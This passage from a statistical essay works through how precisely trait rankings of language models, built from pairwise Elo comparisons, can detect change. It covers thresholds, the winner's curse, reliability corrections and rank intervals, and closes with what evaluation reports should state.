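The factor of 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the √2 accounts for error in both scores. With 10,256 trials, a trait in the middle of the ranking has a standard error of 29.2 Elo points, so its smallest detectable change is about 81 points. A trait that rises by 81 points goes from winning 50% of its matches to winning 61%.

This threshold applies to one trait that the auditor chose before seeing the data. An auditor who looks for the largest change among all 144 traits needs a higher threshold. Between two runs of an unchanged model, about seven traits would move by more than 81 points by chance, and the largest move would typically be close to 120. The auditor can keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% by dividing the 5% among the 144 traits, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.58 and the threshold to about 148 points.

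| What the auditor tests | Multiplier | 10,256 trials per run | 25,000 trials per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait named in advance | 1.96 | 81 | 52 |
| Five traits named in advance | 2.58 | 106 | 68 |
| The largest change among all 144 | 3.58 | 148 | 94 |

Naming traits in advance therefore helps a lot, and a constitution makes it easy. Before training on the *loving* constitution, an auditor could write down that *gentle*, *loving* and *patient* should rise, that *arrogant* should fall, and that *sycophantic* needs watching. The 68-point threshold then applies to those five traits, and the higher threshold applies to unexpected changes in any others.

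The table assumes mid-ranked traits, independent trials and a Bradley-Terry fit. When the two scores have different standard errors, the threshold is 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which *A Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests* uses for knee replacement patients. For a trait that goes from winning 50% of its matches to winning 90%, the threshold is about 111 points. Sequential Elo scores with K at 32 fluctuate so much that the threshold is about 140 points even for a trait named in advance. Running both models on the same pairs and messages lowers the threshold because some of the error is shared and cancels. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the 81-point threshold falls to 68.

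An auditor can avoid most of these assumptions by running the same model twice. The threshold is then 1.96 or 3.58 times the standard deviation of the 144 differences between the two runs.

#### Detectable and important

With 100,000 trials, the smallest detectable change for one trait is 26 points, equivalent to going from winning 50% of matches to winning 54%. Users might never notice a change that small. De Vet and colleagues distinguish detectable changes from important ones, which have to be judged by an outside standard, such as whether patients say they feel better. In the studies they review, the smallest important change was about one standard error if it was defined as patients feeling slightly or somewhat better, and about two and a half standard errors if it was defined as feeling a good deal better.

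For a trait ranking, the outside standard could be readers' judgments of which model's replies are gentler. The auditor could then use the smallest Elo difference that most readers notice as a margin. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes tests of whether a difference exceeds a margin rather than zero. If that margin is 50 points, a trait named in advance would need a measured change of about 50 + 81 = 131 points to pass such a test in the smaller design.

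### Traits chosen because they changed most

Maiya and colleagues chart the five traits that rose most and the five that fell most after training. A trait is more likely to make such a list if noise happened to move it in the same direction as its real change, so the list exaggerates the changes, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score is overstated on leaderboards, which rank models rather than traits. In their snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, which covers 173 models on 500 programming tasks, they estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is 0.9 percentage points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

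A list of traits exaggerates changes more when the real changes are small relative to the noise. The auditor can correct for this by shrinking the measured changes in the same way as shifts between contexts. With 25,000 trials per run, the noise in a difference has a standard deviation of about 26 points. If character training shifts traits by amounts with a standard deviation of 120 points, about 95% of a large measured rise is real. If a minor update shifts them with a standard deviation of only 20 points, a trait that seems to have risen by 70 points has probably risen by about 26, and the rest of the measured rise is luck.

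*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this sort of prediction on accuracy scores. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, and the program measured which one did best on a small set of questions. On questions not used to pick the winner, its advantage shrank by about as much as the noise model implied.

#### Correcting it with a second run

The auditor chooses the traits using the first run and measures them using the second. Luck in the first run can't affect the second, so the changes measured there aren't exaggerated.

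The second run has to include both models, because a trait can top the list by scoring too high after training or too low before it. If the auditor reruns only the trained model and reuses the original model's old scores, about half of the exaggeration in the difference remains.

An auditor who can't run new trials can split the existing ones in half. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomized experiments, notes that splitting widens the intervals and may pick the wrong winner. Swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision. Gilg and colleagues took a simpler precaution when listing their characters' favourite tasks, including only those whose scores were less uncertain than the median. This excludes the worst flukes but doesn't correct the remaining scores.

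### Comparing nine models

Krishna and colleagues report Spearman correlations ranging from 0.636 (Qwen3 VL and Trinity Mini) to 0.906 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1), with a mean of 0.763 across all 36 pairs of models. They conclude that developers have converged on a similar character.

A mean of 0.763 is possible without close agreement on the order of individual traits. If two models agreed on which 29 traits belong at the top and which 29 belong at the bottom, but ordered the traits within each group, and the 86 in between, at random, their rankings would correlate at 0.77.

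We also can't tell from the mean how much the models really differ without rerunning the same model to measure reliability. If each ranking has a reliability of 0.92, correcting for noise raises the mean to 0.83, and the models do differ. If the reliability is 0.75, the corrected mean is about 1, and noise could account for all the differences. The lower limit of about 0.82 estimated earlier makes a reliability that low unlikely for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but it doesn't cover the other seven models. One rerun would measure a model's reliability fairly precisely, since with 144 traits a rerun correlation of 0.92 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.89 to 0.94.

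An auditor needs to rerun each model before claiming that some pairs of models are more alike than others, because the models' scores are not equally spread out and so may not be equally reliable. Suppose two pairs both have a true correlation of 0.90. The observed correlation would be 0.83 if both models in a pair had a reliability of 0.92, but 0.68 if both had a reliability of 0.75.

Differences in spread also complicate Krishna and colleagues' comparison of how creative the models are. They average each model's scores for 17 creative traits, such as *poetic*, *playful* and *sarcastic*, and describe the Grok, Qwen and Ministral models as more creative because their averages are closer to 1000. GPT-5.1 has the lowest average, at 757. If it had the same order of preferences but held them half as strongly, every score would move halfway towards 1000 and its creative average would rise to about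 879. Models with higher creative averages do tend to have more tightly bunched scores, with a correlation of 0.87. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation would show whether these models favour creative traits or just have weaker preferences.

#### Disagreement in the middle

Ranks differed most between models for traits in 51st to 100th place, and an earlier estimate put noise at a quarter to a half of the variance in those ranks. The remaining variance doesn't necessarily mean that personality lies in these middle-ranked traits.

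Hall and Miller (2010), in *Modeling the variability of rankings*, studied why the top and bottom of many rankings barely change. Harvard came first in one university ranking every year from 2005 to 2008, while New York University placed 56th, 43rd, 49th and 40th. They attribute this to the crowding of middling scores described earlier, which magnifies the effect on rank of real differences as well as noise. If trait scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, an extra 50 points lifts a trait from about 72nd place to 45th, but lifts one in 10th place only to 4th. Even if models' scores differed as much on traits at the ends as on those in the middle, their rankings would still disagree most in the middle.

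Sorting traits by their average rank adds to the pattern. A trait can only average 10th place across nine models if nearly all of them rank it high, and the standard deviation of its ranks can't exceed about 25 places. If a trait averages 72nd, about half the models could rank it near the top and the rest near the bottom. Comparing the models' rescaled scores instead of their ranks would remove both effects, and a rerun would remove the noise. The released data are enough for the first check.

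Claims about the top and bottom of the ranking are better supported. *Structured* comes first in six of the nine models and no lower than ninth in the others, and every model puts *foolish* and *sycophantic* in its bottom 15. Independent noise wouldn't produce this agreement, but a tendency of the judge that all nine models share might.

#### GPT-4o and GPT-5.1

The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 correlate at 0.831, which corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of 24 places per trait. If two runs of the same model correlated at 0.92, the shift between them would be about 17 places, and noise would account for nearly half of the squared shift between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

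Single traits can still have changed for certain. Assuming bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both models, the ranks imply these changes in Elo points:

| Trait | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Change if the spread is 100 | Change if the spread is 150 | Larger than noise would produce among 144 traits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poetic* | 29th | 124th | −192 | −288 | Yes, in both cases |
| *Patient* | 79th | 17th | +132 | +197 | Only with the wider spread |
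| *Mystical* | 111th | 136th | −83 | −125 | No |

The thresholds for these traits are about 150 to 170 points, a little above 148, because some scores are far from the middle. The fall in *poetic* is very probably real even though it was the largest in the data, but its size may be somewhat exaggerated because it was the largest. The change in *patient* would be convincing if the researchers had named that trait in advance. Users had complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, so an auditor could reasonably have written down *warm* or *enthusiastic* before looking at the results.

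A small change in rank can also correspond to a large change in points. *Structured* rose only eight places, from 9th to 1st, but with a spread of 100 that is about 114 points, compared with about 14 for eight places in the middle of the ranking.

### Three models before and after training

Maiya and colleagues found that the average correlation between their three models rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the *loving* constitution. They interpret this rise as convergence, which is a natural reading because all three models learned from the same constitution and teacher.

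Training also spread the scores out, which by itself makes rankings less noisy and raises the correlations between them. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes the same effect in psychological tasks, which rank people less reliably when their true scores are close together.

The table shows how much of the rise this could explain if reliability is 0.98 after training, for several invented values of reliability before training.

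| Reliability before training | Spread of true scores this implies | True correlation before training | Expected correlation after training with no convergence | Share of the rise explained by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 106 points | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1% |
| 0.88 | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.49 | 12% |
| 0.70 | 28 points | 0.63 | 0.62 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 19 points | 0.88 | 0.86 | 98% |

The last row seems unlikely, for the reason given earlier, but the second column assumes a standard error of 19 points, which a Bradley-Terry fit would give. If the scores came from sequential Elo with K at 32, the error would be about 50 points, and an ordinary spread of 50 would give a reliability of 0.50. Convergence is still the more likely explanation for most of the rise, but that judgement depends on the scoring method more than a reader might expect.

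The existing verdicts could settle the question. An analyst would refit the scores with a Bradley-Terry model, split each model's trials in half to estimate its reliability before and after training, and correct both correlations for unreliability. An analyst could also avoid the correction formula by discarding trials from the trained models until their rankings were as unreliable as the original ones. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* similarly took random subsets of people's data to see how correlations between tasks fall as reliability falls. If the trained models' true scores have a spread of 150, fewer than 3,000 of the 25,000 trials would give a reliability of 0.88. If the correlation stayed far above 0.44 after discarding the other trials, that would be good evidence of convergence.

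Even if the models did converge, they could agree only on broad groups of traits. Two rankings that share the same top 36 and bottom 36 traits but are otherwise random correlate at 0.84. Training on *loving* might have raised the same traits related to kindness and lowered the same harsh ones in all three models, without making their other preferences more alike. Correlating the models' rankings only on traits unrelated to the constitution would show whether this happened.

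### Conclusions that need exact ranks

An interval for a rank shows how precisely a trait's position is known. To calculate it, the tester counts how many other traits score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower, correcting for multiple comparisons. If 24 traits are significantly above *reflective* and 24 are significantly below it, its rank lies between 25th and 120th. With 10,256 trials and a spread of 150, a trait in the exact middle would have about this interval, and the top trait's interval would run from 1st to roughly 20th.

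*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) is free software for computing such intervals. It distinguishes an interval for one item chosen in advance, intervals that hold for all items at once, and the set of items that could belong in the top group. A tester shouldn't simply resample the trials and record each trait's rank. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, also by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), that method captured the true ranks only 66% of the time when some scores were tied, compared with 98% for the counting method. A trait list that contains both *systematic* and *methodical* probably has near-ties, since the two words mean almost the same thing.

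Adding trials improves the order at the top of a ranking only slowly. Hall and Miller show that, for bell-shaped scores, the number of top places that are exactly right grows roughly with the fourth root of the amount of data. Doubling that number would take about sixteen times as many trials.

| Conclusion | What has to be stable |
|---|---|
| The model favours structured, precise replies | The top group |
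| The model avoids *sycophantic* and *foolish* | The bottom group |
| Training on *loving* raised kind traits and lowered harsh ones | The direction of large changes |
| *Poetic* fell from 29th to 124th | The score of one trait, unless the exact places matter |
| *Patient* is the model's 17th strongest trait | Exact ranks |
| Model A is more *playful* than model B because it ranks the trait ten places higher | Exact ranks in both models, usually in the crowded middle |
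| Models differ most in the traits ranked 51st to 100th | The middle of every model's ranking |

When exact ranks can't be determined, Xu and colleagues suggest grouping items with overlapping rank intervals into tiers. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 models share the top tier. Sorting traits into five or six tiers would look less impressive than ranking them from 1 to 144, but readers could rely on the result.

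### What a report should state

- **Trials per trait.** A total of 10,256 sounds large, while 142 comparisons per trait tells the reader how precise a score is. The report should also name the scoring method and, for sequential Elo, the value of K.
- **Reruns.** How many there were, whether they used new pairs and messages, how well they agreed, and how far the most changeable trait moved between them.
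- **Wordings.** The full text of each template, and the agreement between wordings next to the agreement between reruns.
- **Contexts.** Where the messages came from, their mix of topics and languages, and which users, tasks and stages of a conversation the test covered.
- **Changes.** Which traits the auditor named in advance, the smallest detectable change for those and for the rest, and second-run figures for any trait chosen because it had changed.
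- **Intervals for ranks.** These should come with the unit behind them. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on a test of 57 school and professional subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a rank of its own. When they treated the subjects as the observations, which allows for new subjects, several intervals overlapped.
- **The limits of the claim.** A ranking from first messages in a chat supports a claim about first messages in a chat.

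To predict a trait's rank in an untested context, an auditor needs to test many more contexts than testers usually run. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a method for predicting an item's rank on a new task that assumes only that the task comes from the same population as the tested ones. With five tested contexts, the method can guarantee at most about a two-thirds chance that its interval will contain a trait's rank in a sixth context. A 90% guarantee requires 39 contexts, with 5% allowed for noise within each context.
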